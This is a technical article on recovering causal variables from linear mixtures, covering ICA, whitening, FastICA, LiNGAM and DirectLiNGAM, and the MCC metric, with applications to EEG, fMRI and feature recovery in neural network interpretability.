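# Recovering causal variables from linear mixtures, and finding interpretable features in neural networks

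## Linear mixtures and causal variables

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity as voltages at electrodes on the scalp. Current from one patch of cortex spreads through brain, skull and skin to many electrodes, so each electrode records a weighted sum of the activity of many patches. Such a sum is called a linear mixture, and the unrecorded quantities in it are called sources. Blind source separation means recovering the sources from their mixtures without knowing the weights. The same problem arises when several microphones pick up several people talking in one room. It may also arise inside artificial neural networks, where many researchers suspect that the internal state of a layer is a sum of simpler quantities.

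Mixing is a particular problem for working out what causes what. *MERLiN* (Weichwald, Grosse-Wentrup and Gretton, 2015) points out that it makes sense to claim that manipulating activity in the parietal cortex affects a person's attention, but not to claim the same of an electrode's signal. Feeding a false voltage into the amplifier could set the reading to any value without changing anything in the brain. One could also change the reading by changing the brain activity behind it, but that doesn't specify which source to change, and different choices have different effects. A causal variable is a quantity for which it makes sense to say that setting it would, or would not, change another quantity.

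A sum can serve as a causal variable if changing it by a given amount has the same effect regardless of which components change. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, give the example of total cholesterol, the sum of low-density and high-density lipoproteins, which have opposite effects on the risk of heart disease. The effect of raising total cholesterol by ten units therefore depends on which of the two goes up. If both affected the risk equally, total cholesterol could serve as a causal variable.

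Causes cannot be inferred simply from how electrodes vary together. Two sensors that pick up the same source rise and fall together even if no two brain regions interact. Hindriks, Rot and colleagues (2025) count this among the main difficulties of EEG analysis in *Building blocks of functional connectivity measures for aperiodic electrophysiological brain signals*. In a simulation in *Volume Conduction Influences Scalp-Based Connectivity Estimates*, spurious connections appeared between all pairs of scalp channels, even with highly favourable positions for the sources and electrodes. One way to avoid this problem is to use only statistics that mixing alone cannot produce. The current spreads almost instantaneously, so mixing alone cannot make one channel systematically lead another. Hindriks and colleagues based an index of coupling on that asymmetry in time. It can show that two signals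 interact, provided that each signal, taken alone, has the same statistics forwards and backwards in time, but it does not recover the signals.

### Causal models and what data reveal about them

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, giving that variable as a function of its direct causes and a random term of its own, the disturbance. In the basic version the disturbances are independent of one another. Take three variables in a chain:

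C1 = N1
C2 = C1 + N2
C3 = C2 + N3

Here N1, N2 and N3 are independent disturbances with mean zero and variance one. The causal graph, C1 → C2 → C3, has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

An intervention is an outside change to one variable's equation. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, distinguishes perfect interventions, which cut the variable off from all its causes, from soft ones, which change the equation but may leave some of the dependence in place. Replacing the second equation by C2 = 5 is a perfect intervention, and replacing it by C2 = 0.5·C1 + N2 is a soft one. After the perfect intervention, C3 has mean 5 and C1 still has mean 0, so C2 is a cause of C3 and not of C1. If C2 = 5 is only observed, not set, and the disturbances are normally distributed, C1 averages 2.5, because a high C1 is one possible cause of a high C2.

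Interventions on a brain are costly and often impossible, and much of causal inference therefore works from passive recordings. Its classic tool is conditional independence: two variables are independent given a third if, for someone who already knows the third, neither carries any further information about the other. In the chain, C1 and C3 vary together, but all of C1's influence on C3 passes through C2, and once C2 is known C1 adds nothing. With linear equations and normal disturbances, checking this comes down to one piece of arithmetic, the partial covariance

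cov(A, B) − cov(A, C) · cov(B, C) / var(C),

which is zero exactly when A and B are independent given C. For C1 and C3 given C2 it is 1 − (1 × 2)/2 = 0. A standard search algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes the link wherever it finds an independence of this kind. Here it would delete C1–C3 and keep the other two.

This inference needs two assumptions. The Markov property is that separation in the graph implies independence in the data. Faithfulness is the converse, that every independence in the data comes from separation in the graph rather than from coefficients that happen to cancel. Such cancellation occurs, for example, when X1 = N1, X2 = X1 + N2 and X3 = X2 − X1 + N3. X1 has an arrow to X3, but its direct effect exactly offsets its effect through X2, so changing X1 does not change X3.

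Even with both assumptions and unlimited data, conditional independences often don't determine which way the arrows point. The reversed chain C3 → C2 → C1, with suitable coefficients, produces the same normal distribution as the original, and so does a fork in which C2 causes both of the others. Ni uses a system of this form to show that the three graphs fit the data equally well but differ in whether changing the variable at one end would affect the variable at the other.

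### How mixing hides a causal link

Now suppose that sensors stand between the observer and the chain. Write s for the list of sources and x for the list of readings. A linear mixture is

x = As,

where the mixing matrix A is the table of weights: the entry in row i and column j gives the strength with which source j reaches sensor i. Let the sensors read

F1 = C1 + C3
F2 = C2
F3 = C3.

Only sensor F1 mixes the causal variables, while F2 and F3 record C2 and C3 perfectly. The variance of F1 is 6, and the covariances are cov(F1, F2) = 3, cov(F1, F3) = 4 and cov(F2, F3) = 2. The partial covariance of F2 and F3 given F1 is therefore 2 − (3 × 4)/6 = 0, so a conditional-independence test deletes the link between F2 and F3, even though C2 → C3 is a true link.

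| Partial covariance | Causal variables C | Sensors F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, given 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 3, given 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3, given 1 | 1 | 0 |

The algorithm still finds a chain, only with the wrong variable in the middle. Nothing in the output looks suspicious.

Strictly, the zero is a coincidence of the kind that faithfulness rules out. If the first sensor reads C1 + w·C3, the partial covariance of F2 and F3 given F1 is (1 − w)/(1 + 2w + 3w²), which vanishes only at w = 1. But nearby values are hard to tell from zero in practice. At w = 0.9 the partial correlation is about 0.04, and a test at the 5% level needs some 2,000 samples to have an even chance of detecting it. The error in the middle row of the table occurs at any nonzero w, because the partial covariance of F1 and F3 given F2 equals w. Any leakage of C3 into the first sensor therefore removes the one independence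 that identified the chain, and the algorithm keeps a link between 1 and 3 that does not exist. Weichwald and Peters say that such methods are hard to apply directly to brain recordings partly because spatially smeared measurements remove conditional independences in this way.

### Mixed disturbances and hidden causal variables

Linear mixing can enter a causal problem at two different points, and the remedies differ.

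In one case the observed variables are the causal variables, and the mixed quantities are their disturbances. Substituting the chain's equations into one another gives C2 = N1 + N2 and C3 = N1 + N2 + N3. In general, a linear model x = Bx + n, where B holds the direct effects and n the disturbances, solves to

x = (I − B)⁻¹n,

with I the identity matrix. This is a linear mixture whose sources are independent, which is what independent component analysis (ICA), the branch of blind source separation that assumes independent sources, requires. Shimizu, Hyvärinen and colleagues (2012), in *Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA*, showed that the complete causal graph follows if the disturbances are non-Gaussian, the graph has no cycles and no unobserved common cause is at work.

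In the other case the causal variables themselves are hidden, and the instruments record mixtures of them. EEG belongs here, and so do the three sensors above. Call the hidden causal variables z. Then z = Bz + n and x = Az, and together

x = A(I − B)⁻¹n.

For the sensors this gives F1 = 2N1 + N2 + N3, F2 = N1 + N2 and F3 = N1 + N2 + N3. Even if ICA works perfectly and returns the three disturbances with these weights, the weights are the entries of the product A(I − B)⁻¹, and the recordings alone don't determine the mixing A and the causal model B separately. Three unrelated sources that reach the sensors with exactly these weights would produce the same data as a causal chain whose variables are mixed less strongly. An analyst who treats the output of ICA as the causal variables is therefore assuming that the sources are unrelated. Weichwald and colleagues raise this objection to the routine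 use of ICA on EEG, pointing out that if the cortical sources were mutually independent, there would be no cause-effect relationships between them to find.

It is sometimes possible to detect that the sensors are mixtures of hidden causal variables. Solving the sensor equations for the disturbances gives N1 = F1 − F3, N2 = F2 + F3 − F1 and N3 = F3 − F2, each of which involves at least two sensors. An acyclic causal graph must have at least one variable with no causes, and that variable's disturbance would involve no other variable. Therefore, no acyclic graph over F1, F2 and F3 fits. This check works only if the disturbances are non-Gaussian enough for ICA to find them, and it can miss other mixtures.

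Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal (2024), in *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants*, treat the recovery of hidden, causally related variables as a generalisation of both ICA and linear structural models. Setting B to zero gives ordinary ICA, and setting A to the identity gives a linear structural model, whose variables are mixtures of the disturbances. Splitting the product requires further information, usually data from several environments, which are conditions under which some of the causal equations differ. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (2022) proves that it is sufficient to have one data set without interventions, plus one for each hidden variable with a perfect intervention on that variable.

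### Recovery up to permutation and scaling

Some ambiguity remains no matter how much data we have. Doubling a source and halving its column of weights leaves every reading unchanged, and so does swapping two sources along with their columns. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, shows this for arbitrary reorderings and rescalings, including negative rescalings. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the distribution of the data, given the assumptions, determines it up to stated ambiguities. Identifying sources "up to permutation and scaling" means recovering the right variables in an unknown order, with unknown signs and units.

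*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with an electrical circuit that has a temperature T, a resistance R, a current I and a voltage V. A method that returns 2T, −R, 0.5I and 3V has recovered all four up to permutation and scaling. A method that returns four different blends of T, R, I and V has identified none of them, though it may have kept all the information, since a linear formula would turn the blends back into the originals. The difference matters for causal purposes because relabelling and rescaling preserve the pattern of arrows, whereas a rotation, as Ni notes, can change which weights are zero and therefore change the graph.

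The usual score for this kind of recovery is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). One computes the correlation between every true variable and every recovered one, finds the one-to-one matching that makes the absolute correlations largest overall, and averages them. For d variables, in the notation of *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023), this is

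MCC = max over π of (1/d) Σⱼ |C(j, π(j))|,

where C holds the correlations and π runs over all possible matchings. Absolute values make the score blind to sign, correlations make it blind to units, and the matching makes it blind to order.

Let z1 and z2 be independent with unit variance, and suppose that a method returns (z1 + z2)/√2 and (z1 − z2)/√2. Adding the two outputs and dividing by √2 gives z1, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2 gives z2. A linear regression from the outputs to the true variables therefore has an R² (the share of variance explained) of 1. Yet each output has an absolute correlation of only 1/√2 with either true variable, so the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.71. R² would also be 1 if the method had returned z1 and z2 themselves, so it doesn't distinguish blends from separated variables, although MCC does in this case.

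The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) reliably shows whether a method has separated the true variables only when those variables are uncorrelated. Suppose the outputs are 2z1 + z2 and z1 + 2z2. If z1 and z2 are independent, the MCC is 0.89. If they have a correlation of 0.9, it rises to 0.99, although the outputs are the same mixtures. Joshi and colleagues proved, for the general linear mixtures they studied, that the MCC approaches 1 as the correlation between the true variables approaches 1. This is a particular problem for causal work because variables that cause one another are usually correlated.

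They also found that the MCC stayed at 1.0 in their tests for a method that recovered a single variable and lost the rest, because the score counts only matched pairs. Chance inflates the score when there are few samples. Pure noise scored 0.83 when there were half as many recovered variables as samples, so they advise reporting the score of a random baseline next to any MCC. Computing the MCC also requires knowing the true variables, which mostly limits its use to simulations and specially built test data.

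### Activations, features and superposition

A neural network transforms its input layer by layer, and a layer's activation is the vector of numbers it produces for a given input. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, or the coefficient along that direction, that researchers take to represent one meaningful property, such as a text being in French. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) formalizes the hypothesis that an activation is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each feature, each multiplied by the feature's strength for that input. This hypothesis has the form x = As, with features as sources. Whether real activations fit it is an empirical question.

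If they do, the mixture probably contains more features than the layer has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states as a claim that features far outnumber dimensions, a layer represents the extra features by giving features overlapping directions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five features in a plane, their directions 72° apart like the corners of a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, reading off either of them by projection gives 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, instead of 1. The extra 0.31 is interference from the neighbour. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at a time. Sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions, also rely on this sparsity to separate features. Without some such assumption,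 the five feature strengths can't be recovered even if A is known, because two readings cannot determine five unknowns.

### Variables of the world and variables of the computation

The causal variables behind a brain recording are clearly meant to be events in the brain, but for a neural network they could be either units inside the model or factors in the world that generated the data. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, trace some of the confusion to the word "feature". Interpretability researchers use it for units inside the model that they can intervene on, without assuming anything about what produced the data. Researchers in causal representation learning, which tries to recover hidden causal variables, assume that factors in the world generated the observations and ask whether a method recovers those factors.

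Variables in the world and a model's features for them can have different causal relations. In the world, rain makes people carry umbrellas. A language model that processes the sentence "everyone in the street had an umbrella" may compute a feature for rain from a feature for umbrellas, which reverses the causal direction. Both causal graphs can be correct, since one describes the world and the other describes the model's computation. Intervening on the rain feature might change the words the model produces, but it won't show how rain affects umbrella use in the world.

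Interventions are at least well defined for variables of the computation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats a variable as a node in the model's computation graph that stores an intermediate result, and an intervention as a modification of that graph. An experimenter can overwrite an activation and run the remaining layers, and the change affects everything computed from it, whereas nothing is computed from an electrode's reading in the system it records. An activation is therefore already a causal variable of the computation, before any unmixing. It remains an open question whether a particular direction recovered from it has the role in the computation that its label suggests.

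Being able to read a property off the activations does not settle this. Joshi and colleagues cite experiments by Elazar and colleagues on BERT, an early language model from Google. The experiments removed linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, from BERT's activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. How much the model depended on a property did not correlate with how accurately a classifier could read that property off the activations.

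## Separating independent sources and reading a causal graph from them

ICA has to find both the mixing matrix A and the sources s from the readings x = As alone. The covariances of the readings only partly determine A. The scale of a source is arbitrary, so we can give every source mean zero and variance one. The covariance matrix of the readings is then AAᵀ, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. For n sensors and n sources, A has n² unknown entries, but a covariance matrix is symmetric and contains only n(n + 1)/2 different numbers. This is n(n − 1)/2 too few, or one too few for two sources and 45 too few for ten.

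### The rotation that whitening leaves

Most ICA methods begin with whitening, a linear transformation after which the readings are uncorrelated and each has variance one. If the columns of E are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix and D is the diagonal matrix of its eigenvalues, one such transformation is

x̃ = Vx, with V = E D^(−1/2) Eᵀ.

Substituting x = As gives x̃ = (VA)s. Both x̃ and s have the identity as their covariance matrix, so (VA)(VA)ᵀ = I. This means VA is orthogonal, so it can rotate or reflect the data but not stretch them. An orthogonal matrix has n(n − 1)/2 free parameters, which equals the shortfall above. Whitening therefore uses all the information in the covariances and leaves only a rotation or reflection unknown.

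Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, illustrate this with two independent sources, each uniform between −√3 and √3. A scatter plot of the sources fills a square. The mixture x1 = 2s1 + 3s2, x2 = 2s1 + s2 turns the square into a parallelogram, and whitening turns the parallelogram back into a square, tilted by an unknown angle. The two coordinates are uncorrelated at every tilt but independent only when the sides of the square are parallel to the axes. At a tilt of 45°, the square stands on a corner, so when one coordinate is at its largest, the other must be zero.

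Gaussian sources offer no such clue. Two independent standard normal variables have the joint density

p(x1, x2) = (1/2π) exp(−(x1² + x2²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. The scatter plot is a round cloud with no sides to line up. Forré gives the general statement: rotating a vector of independent standard normal sources by any orthogonal matrix leaves its distribution exactly as it was. No amount of data can reveal the angle.

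Comon proved in 1994 that, with as many sensors as sources, ICA can identify the mixing up to permutation and scaling if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) traces this result to the Darmois–Skitovich theorem: if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian. Suppose some rotation Q turns the true sources s into outputs Qs that are also independent. Each non-Gaussian source can then contribute to only one output, so its column of Q has a single nonzero entry, 1 or −1. If only one source is Gaussian, the others account for all but one of the outputs, and the Gaussian source must be the remaining one, so Q only reorders the sources and flips signs. If two sources were Gaussian, two outputs would remain, and any rotation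 of that pair would fit the data equally well.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) reaches the same conclusion from the curvature of the log-density. For a standard normal source, the second derivative of the log-density is −1 everywhere, but for a non-Gaussian source it varies. The log-density of independent sources is a sum with one term per source, so its matrix of second derivatives is diagonal. At a point where the diagonal entries all differ, the eigenvectors of that matrix determine the sources' axes. A single Gaussian source contributes an entry that is always −1, which can still differ from the others. With two Gaussian sources, two entries are always equal, so the axes in the plane of those two sources cannot be determined.

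### Searching for the least Gaussian direction

By the central limit theorem, sums of many independent variables tend towards a Gaussian distribution, and even a sum of two is usually closer to Gaussian than its parts. An algorithm can therefore look for the directions in which the whitened data are least Gaussian. A simple measure of this is the excess kurtosis,

kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3(E[y²])²,

which is zero for a Gaussian variable, typically positive for distributions with a sharp peak and heavy tails, and negative for flat ones. The kurtosis of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their kurtoses, and multiplying a variable by a multiplies its kurtosis by a⁴.

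A uniform source with unit variance has E[s⁴] = 1.8 and so a kurtosis of −1.2. With two such sources, an output at angle θ from the first true axis is y = cosθ·s1 + sinθ·s2, and

kurt(y) = −1.2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

This is −1.2 on the true axes, −0.75 at 30° and −0.6 at 45°. The analyst doesn't know θ, but can rotate the direction, compute the output's kurtosis each time, and stop where it is farthest from zero. If the second source is Gaussian, the formula becomes −1.2cos⁴θ, which is still farthest from zero along the first source, and the second source lies at right angles to it. If both are Gaussian, the kurtosis is zero at every angle.

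FastICA, which Hyvärinen published in 1999, does this search without trying every angle:

1. Subtract the mean from each reading and whiten the result.
2. Choose a random vector w of length one. The current output is y = wᵀx̃.
3. Replace w by E[x̃ g(y)] − E[g′(y)]w, where the averages run over all samples, g is a nonlinear function and g′ is its derivative.
4. Divide the new w by its length. Go back to step 3 until w stays on the same line.
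5. For each further source, start from another random vector. After every update, subtract its projections onto the vectors already found, then rescale it to length one.
6. Collect the vectors as the columns of a matrix Q. The estimated unmixing matrix is W = QᵀV, and the estimated sources are Wx.

With g(y) = y³, the algorithm searches for extreme kurtosis. For the two uniform sources, step 3 turns w = (cosθ, sinθ), written in the coordinates of the true sources, into −1.2(cos³θ, sin³θ). Each round therefore cubes the tangent of the angle. It also flips the sign of w, which doesn't matter. A search that starts at 30° moves to 10.9°, then to 0.4°, then to less than a ten-thousandth of a degree. A search that starts at exactly 45° stays there, but the slightest deviation sends it to one of the two sources.

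Real data are less kind to kurtosis, because fourth powers magnify outliers. In a sample of 1,000, one faulty reading ten standard deviations from the mean adds 10 to the average of y⁴, which is enough to swamp a true kurtosis of −1.2. Hyvärinen and Oja therefore recommend functions that grow more slowly, such as G(y) = log cosh y, whose derivative is g(y) = tanh y. The quantity

(E[G(y)] − E[G(ν)])²,

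where ν is a standard normal variable, then serves as a rough measure of negentropy. Negentropy is the amount by which the entropy of y falls short of that of a Gaussian variable with the same variance, and it is zero only if y is Gaussian. They also show that, for uncorrelated outputs of unit variance, the sum of the negentropies equals a constant minus the mutual information between the outputs. Mutual information measures dependence of every kind, so making the outputs as non-Gaussian as possible also makes them as independent as possible.

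### Time structure as an alternative

Shuffling the samples of a recording would change nothing in the method so far, since it ignores their order. But the present value of a source often helps to predict its next value, and that gives a second way to find the rotation. Let cᵢ(τ) be the autocovariance of source i, that is, the covariance between its values τ steps apart. For the whitened readings,

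E[x̃(t + τ)x̃(t)ᵀ] = (VA) diag(c₁(τ), …, cₙ(τ)) (VA)ᵀ.

If the autocovariances at that lag all differ, the eigenvectors of this matrix are, up to sign, the columns of the missing rotation VA.

If successive values of two Gaussian sources, s1 and s2, have correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 respectively, the outputs at 45°, (s1 + s2)/√2 and (s1 − s2)/√2, are uncorrelated at any one moment. But the covariance between one output and the next value of the other is (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4, and it is zero only when the outputs align with the sources. If both correlations were 0.5, this covariance would be zero at every angle, and the analyst would need other lags or non-Gaussianity to separate the sources. *Sample Dependence-Aware Blind Source Separation for Linear Causal Discovery* (Kumbasar, Kumbasar and Adali, 2026) gives the general condition for separating Gaussian sources this way, which is that their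 autocovariance functions must not be proportional to one another.

### From an unmixing matrix to a causal graph

When the instruments record the causal variables themselves, ICA recovers the disturbances, and the causal graph can be read from the unmixing matrix. Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006) based the LiNGAM method on this in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*. The disturbances must be independent and non-Gaussian, and the graph must have no cycles. An unobserved common cause would break the independence by making the disturbances of its effects vary together.

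Rearranging x = Bx + e gives (I − B)x = e, so the unmixing matrix is W = I − B, the inverse of the mixing matrix (I − B)⁻¹ found earlier. The entry in row i and column j of B is the direct effect of xⱼ on xᵢ. With the variables in causal order, all the nonzero entries of B lie below the diagonal, so W has ones on the diagonal and zeros above it, and the inverse always exists. ICA returns the rows of W in an arbitrary order and with arbitrary scales. In most uses of ICA that is harmless, but here each row has to go with the right variable. The full procedure is as follows:

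1. Run ICA on the data to obtain W.
2. Reorder the rows of W so that no entry on the diagonal is zero.
3. Divide each row by its diagonal entry.
4. Set B = I − W.
5. Find an order of the variables in which all the nonzero entries of B lie below the diagonal. This is a causal order.
6. Prune the links that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Suppose that the true equations are x1 = e1 and x2 = 0.8x1 + e2, and that ICA returns the rows (−1.6, 2) and (3, 0). The second row has a zero on the diagonal, so the rows must be swapped. Dividing (3, 0) by 3 and (−1.6, 2) by 2 gives (1, 0) and (−0.8, 1). Subtracting this matrix from the identity gives B, with rows (0, 0) and (0.8, 0). Its only nonzero entry is the effect of 0.8 from x1 on x2. Because ICA scales its outputs to unit variance, the standard deviations of e1 and e2 are the reciprocals of the divisors, 1/3 and 1/2.

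Only one row order gives a nonzero diagonal, because the graph has no cycles. A variable without causes has a row with one nonzero entry, so that row fits only in the variable's own place. The next variable in the causal order has a nonzero entry in its own column and may have others in the columns of earlier variables. Those variables' places are already taken, so its row must also go in its own place, and the same holds for each later variable. The argument fails if the graph has feedback. If x1 = 0.5x2 + e1 and x2 = 0.4x1 + e2, both row orders give a nonzero diagonal, and the wrong one implies effects of 2.5 and 2 instead of 0.5 and 0.4.

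Estimates from real data contain no exact zeros, so Shimizu and colleagues choose the row order that minimises the sum of 1/|Wᵢᵢ| over the diagonal entries. If ICA had returned 0.05 instead of 0 in the example, the wrong order would score 20.6 and the right one 0.8. To find a causal order for many variables, their algorithm sets the smallest entries of B, in absolute value, to zero and checks whether the remaining links form a graph without cycles. If they don't, it sets the next smallest entry to zero and checks again, repeating until they do.

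The pruning step combines a significance test on each link with tests of whether the whole model still fits after the link is removed. In 1,000 simulated data sets with five variables and 1,000 samples, this kept 90.5% of the true links and wrongly added 12.3% of the absent ones. With 10,000 samples, the figures were 97.1% and 7.4%. The method did worse with ten variables, keeping 80.6% of the true links and adding 22.0% of the absent ones at 1,000 samples.

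LiNGAM does not need the faithfulness assumption. In the earlier example of cancelling effects, where X3 = X2 − X1 + N3, a search based on conditional independence can drop the link from X1 to X3. If the disturbances are non-Gaussian, ICA still recovers the row (1, −1, 1) for X3, which gives both direct effects.

Shimizu and colleagues also tried LiNGAM on 22 economic and environmental time series, treating the three, five or seven consecutive values in a window as the variables. The correct order was known, since causes come before effects. LiNGAM consistently found the correct order in five series and the reverse in nine, estimated no links in one, and gave inconsistent results in seven. Some of the reversals can be explained. Daily IBM share prices, for instance, resemble a random walk, in which each value is the last one plus an independent step, and the researchers expected no detectable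 direction of time in such a series. The windows also break the model's assumptions, because values from just before a window can affect several values inside it. Even so, LiNGAM was wrong in nine of the 14 series where it gave a consistent direction, so getting the same answer on every run is weak evidence that the answer is right.

### DirectLiNGAM

The ICA step can also go wrong when the model is correct. FastICA starts from random vectors and may converge to a poor solution. The reordering steps also depend on units of measurement. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres rescales a column of W, which can make a true link look negligible compared with an estimation error. *DirectLiNGAM* (Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues, 2011) keeps the model but replaces ICA with a series of regressions.

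The example above shows why regression can reveal causal direction. Regressing x2 on x1 gives a coefficient of 0.8 and leaves the residual e2, which is independent of x1. Regressing x1 on x2 gives a coefficient of about 0.28 and leaves the residual 0.78e1 − 0.28e2, which least squares guarantees is uncorrelated with x2. But x2 = 0.8e1 + e2 contains the same two disturbances, so by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem the residual and x2 can be independent only if both disturbances are Gaussian. In that case the reversed model fits as well as the true one, and the direction can't be determined from the data.

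DirectLiNGAM applies this test to every variable. It regresses all the others on each candidate and uses an estimate of mutual information to measure how strongly the candidate depends on the residuals. The candidate with the least dependence goes first in the causal order. The algorithm then replaces the other variables with their residuals, which removes the effect of the chosen variable, and repeats the search. With p variables, this takes p − 1 rounds. Ordinary regressions in the resulting order then give the entries of B. The method is guaranteed to find the right answer if the data follow the model exactly and the sample is infinite.

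In simulations with sparse graphs of 100 variables and 2,000 samples, the median distance between the estimated and true B (the square root of the summed squared errors) was 2.35 for DirectLiNGAM and 36.52 for the ICA version. DirectLiNGAM was more accurate in every condition, though each condition had only five data sets. In the 100-variable case, it took 19.9 hours of processor time, compared with about 1.2 minutes for the ICA version. Its time fell to 7.5 hours when the researchers gave it about half of the facts about which variables affect which.

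They also tested both methods on a double pendulum, a pendulum hanging from the end of another. The data were 2,035 video measurements of the two angles and two angular speeds, and they expected from the physics that the angles would mainly determine the speeds. DirectLiNGAM found significant links from the angles to the speeds, as expected, along with a link between the two angles that explained only 1% of the variance. The ICA version put the variables in the same order, but its estimates varied so much across resampled data that none of its links was significant. The true relations are probably nonlinear, so this tests both the methods' accuracy and how well they work when their linear model is wrong.

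### Using non-Gaussianity and time structure together

LiNGAM treats samples as independent, so the researchers removed the dependence between successive measurements before analysing the pendulum. Kumbasar and colleagues use that dependence instead. Their model is x(t) = Bx(t) + e(t), where the disturbances e(t) may depend on their past values. After separating the sources, they follow LiNGAM's steps with a different pruning rule. They compare versions of this method that differ only in the separation algorithm. FastICA and EBM use only non-Gaussianity, WASOBI uses only time structure, and ERBM uses both. They also include DirectLiNGAM, which relies on non-Gaussianity.

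The simulations used random acyclic graphs of 20 variables, in which each possible link was present with a probability of about one in ten. There were four settings, with 50 trials in each. Every disturbance was either non-Gaussian and independent over time or Gaussian and correlated over time, and no two Gaussian disturbances had the same correlation between successive values.

| Disturbances | FastICA, EBM, DirectLiNGAM | WASOBI | ERBM |
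|---|---|---|---|
| All non-Gaussian | Good | Poor | Near-perfect |
| 80% non-Gaussian, 20% Gaussian with memory | Good, but no guarantee of a complete graph | Poor | Near-perfect |
| 20% non-Gaussian, 80% Gaussian with memory | Degraded | No guarantee of a complete graph | Near-perfect |
| All Gaussian with memory | Fail | Best | Near-perfect, given more samples |

Methods that use only one kind of information fail in the mixed settings. With 16 non-Gaussian disturbances and four Gaussian ones, non-Gaussianity can't separate the four from one another, and time structure can't separate the 16. EBM models the shapes of distributions more flexibly than FastICA but did no better, which suggests that the problem was missing information rather than poor fit. Using both kinds of information requires more samples. When all the disturbances were Gaussian, WASOBI ranked the true links almost perfectly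 with about 2,000 samples, while ERBM needed nearly 10,000. FastICA likewise did better than ERBM on small samples when all the disturbances were non-Gaussian.

The researchers then analysed functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of 250 healthy people at rest, with 224 time points per person. The variables were the activity of seven brain networks, five subcortical and two auditory, which an earlier separation step had extracted from the scans. Nobody knows the true causal graph, so the researchers measured how stable the estimated directions were. They resampled the 250 people 500 times, estimated a graph from each resample, and recorded the fraction Pᵢⱼ of graphs in which network i was a direct or indirect cause of network j. The stability score is the average of |Pᵢⱼ − Pⱼᵢ| over all pairs. It is 1 if each pair keeps the same direction in every resample and 0 if the two directions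 are equally common for every pair.

ERBM scored 0.73, WASOBI 0.57, DirectLiNGAM 0.45 and FastICA 0.42. For every pair of an auditory and a subcortical network, ERBM placed the auditory network downstream in over 90% of resamples. WASOBI showed the same pattern less uniformly. But the two methods disagreed about two subcortical networks. ERBM made the third network a cause of the second in 79% of resamples, while WASOBI made the second a cause of the third in 86%. An acyclic graph can't contain both edges, so at least one method must be wrong about this pair, even though each gave the same answer in most resamples.

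Resampling people shows how much an estimate depends on who was in the sample, but it can't reveal an error that every sample shares, such as the influence of a brain region outside the seven networks. Kumbasar and colleagues list such unobserved causes as a limitation, along with the artificial jumps where one person's recording ends and the next begins, and the assumption that all 250 people have the same graph. The scores are therefore evidence that time structure makes estimated directions more reproducible, but not that the directions are correct.

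### Unobserved common causes

Suppose that an unobserved variable h affects both x1 and x2:

x1 = h + e1
x2 = 0.8x1 + 0.5h + e2.

The two observed variables are now mixtures of three independent sources. Substituting gives x2 = 1.3h + 0.8e1 + e2, so the columns of the mixing matrix are (1, 1.3) for h, (1, 0.8) for e1 and (0, 1) for e2. Standard ICA estimates only two sources, so it can't recover these columns. Overcomplete ICA allows more sources than observed variables. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* explains that the mixing matrix is still identifiable if no source is Gaussian and no two columns are proportional. The values of the three sources can't be recovered, but the causal graph depends only on the matrix.

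The algorithm Hoyer, Shimizu and Kerminen give in *Estimation of linear, non-gaussian causal models* tries every way of assigning columns to observed and hidden variables and keeps those that yield a valid acyclic model in which no effects cancel exactly. In the example, (0, 1) can't belong to a hidden common cause because it affects only one variable, but either of the other two columns could. If (1, 1.3) belongs to h, the effect of x1 on x2 is 0.8, and if (1, 0.8) belongs to h, the effect is 1.3. Both models produce exactly the same data. x1 affects x2 in both, with only these two possible strengths.

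Measuring another variable can resolve the ambiguity. If h also affects some x3 that x1 does not affect, the column for h has a nonzero third entry and the column for e1 has a zero there, so the two are no longer interchangeable. Hoyer and colleagues conjecture that a model is uniquely identifiable exactly when no hidden variable has effects limited to an observed variable and its descendants. Their simulations support the conjecture, but they had no proof. Estimating the columns from data is harder than interpreting them. They demonstrated the estimation with three observed variables and one hidden one, with the distributions of all the disturbances known in advance, and they knew of no method that was reliable in high dimensions.

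Data from several domains, such as different populations or experimental conditions, offer another remedy. For a simple example without hidden causes, let x1 = e1 and x2 = 0.8x1 + e2 in two domains. Both disturbances are normal with variance one, except that e1 has variance four in the second domain. Regressing x2 on x1 gives a coefficient of 0.8 in both domains, while regressing x1 on x2 gives 0.49 in the first and 0.90 in the second. Only the regression in the causal direction has a stable coefficient, so the change in variance identifies that direction, which would otherwise require non-Gaussian disturbances.

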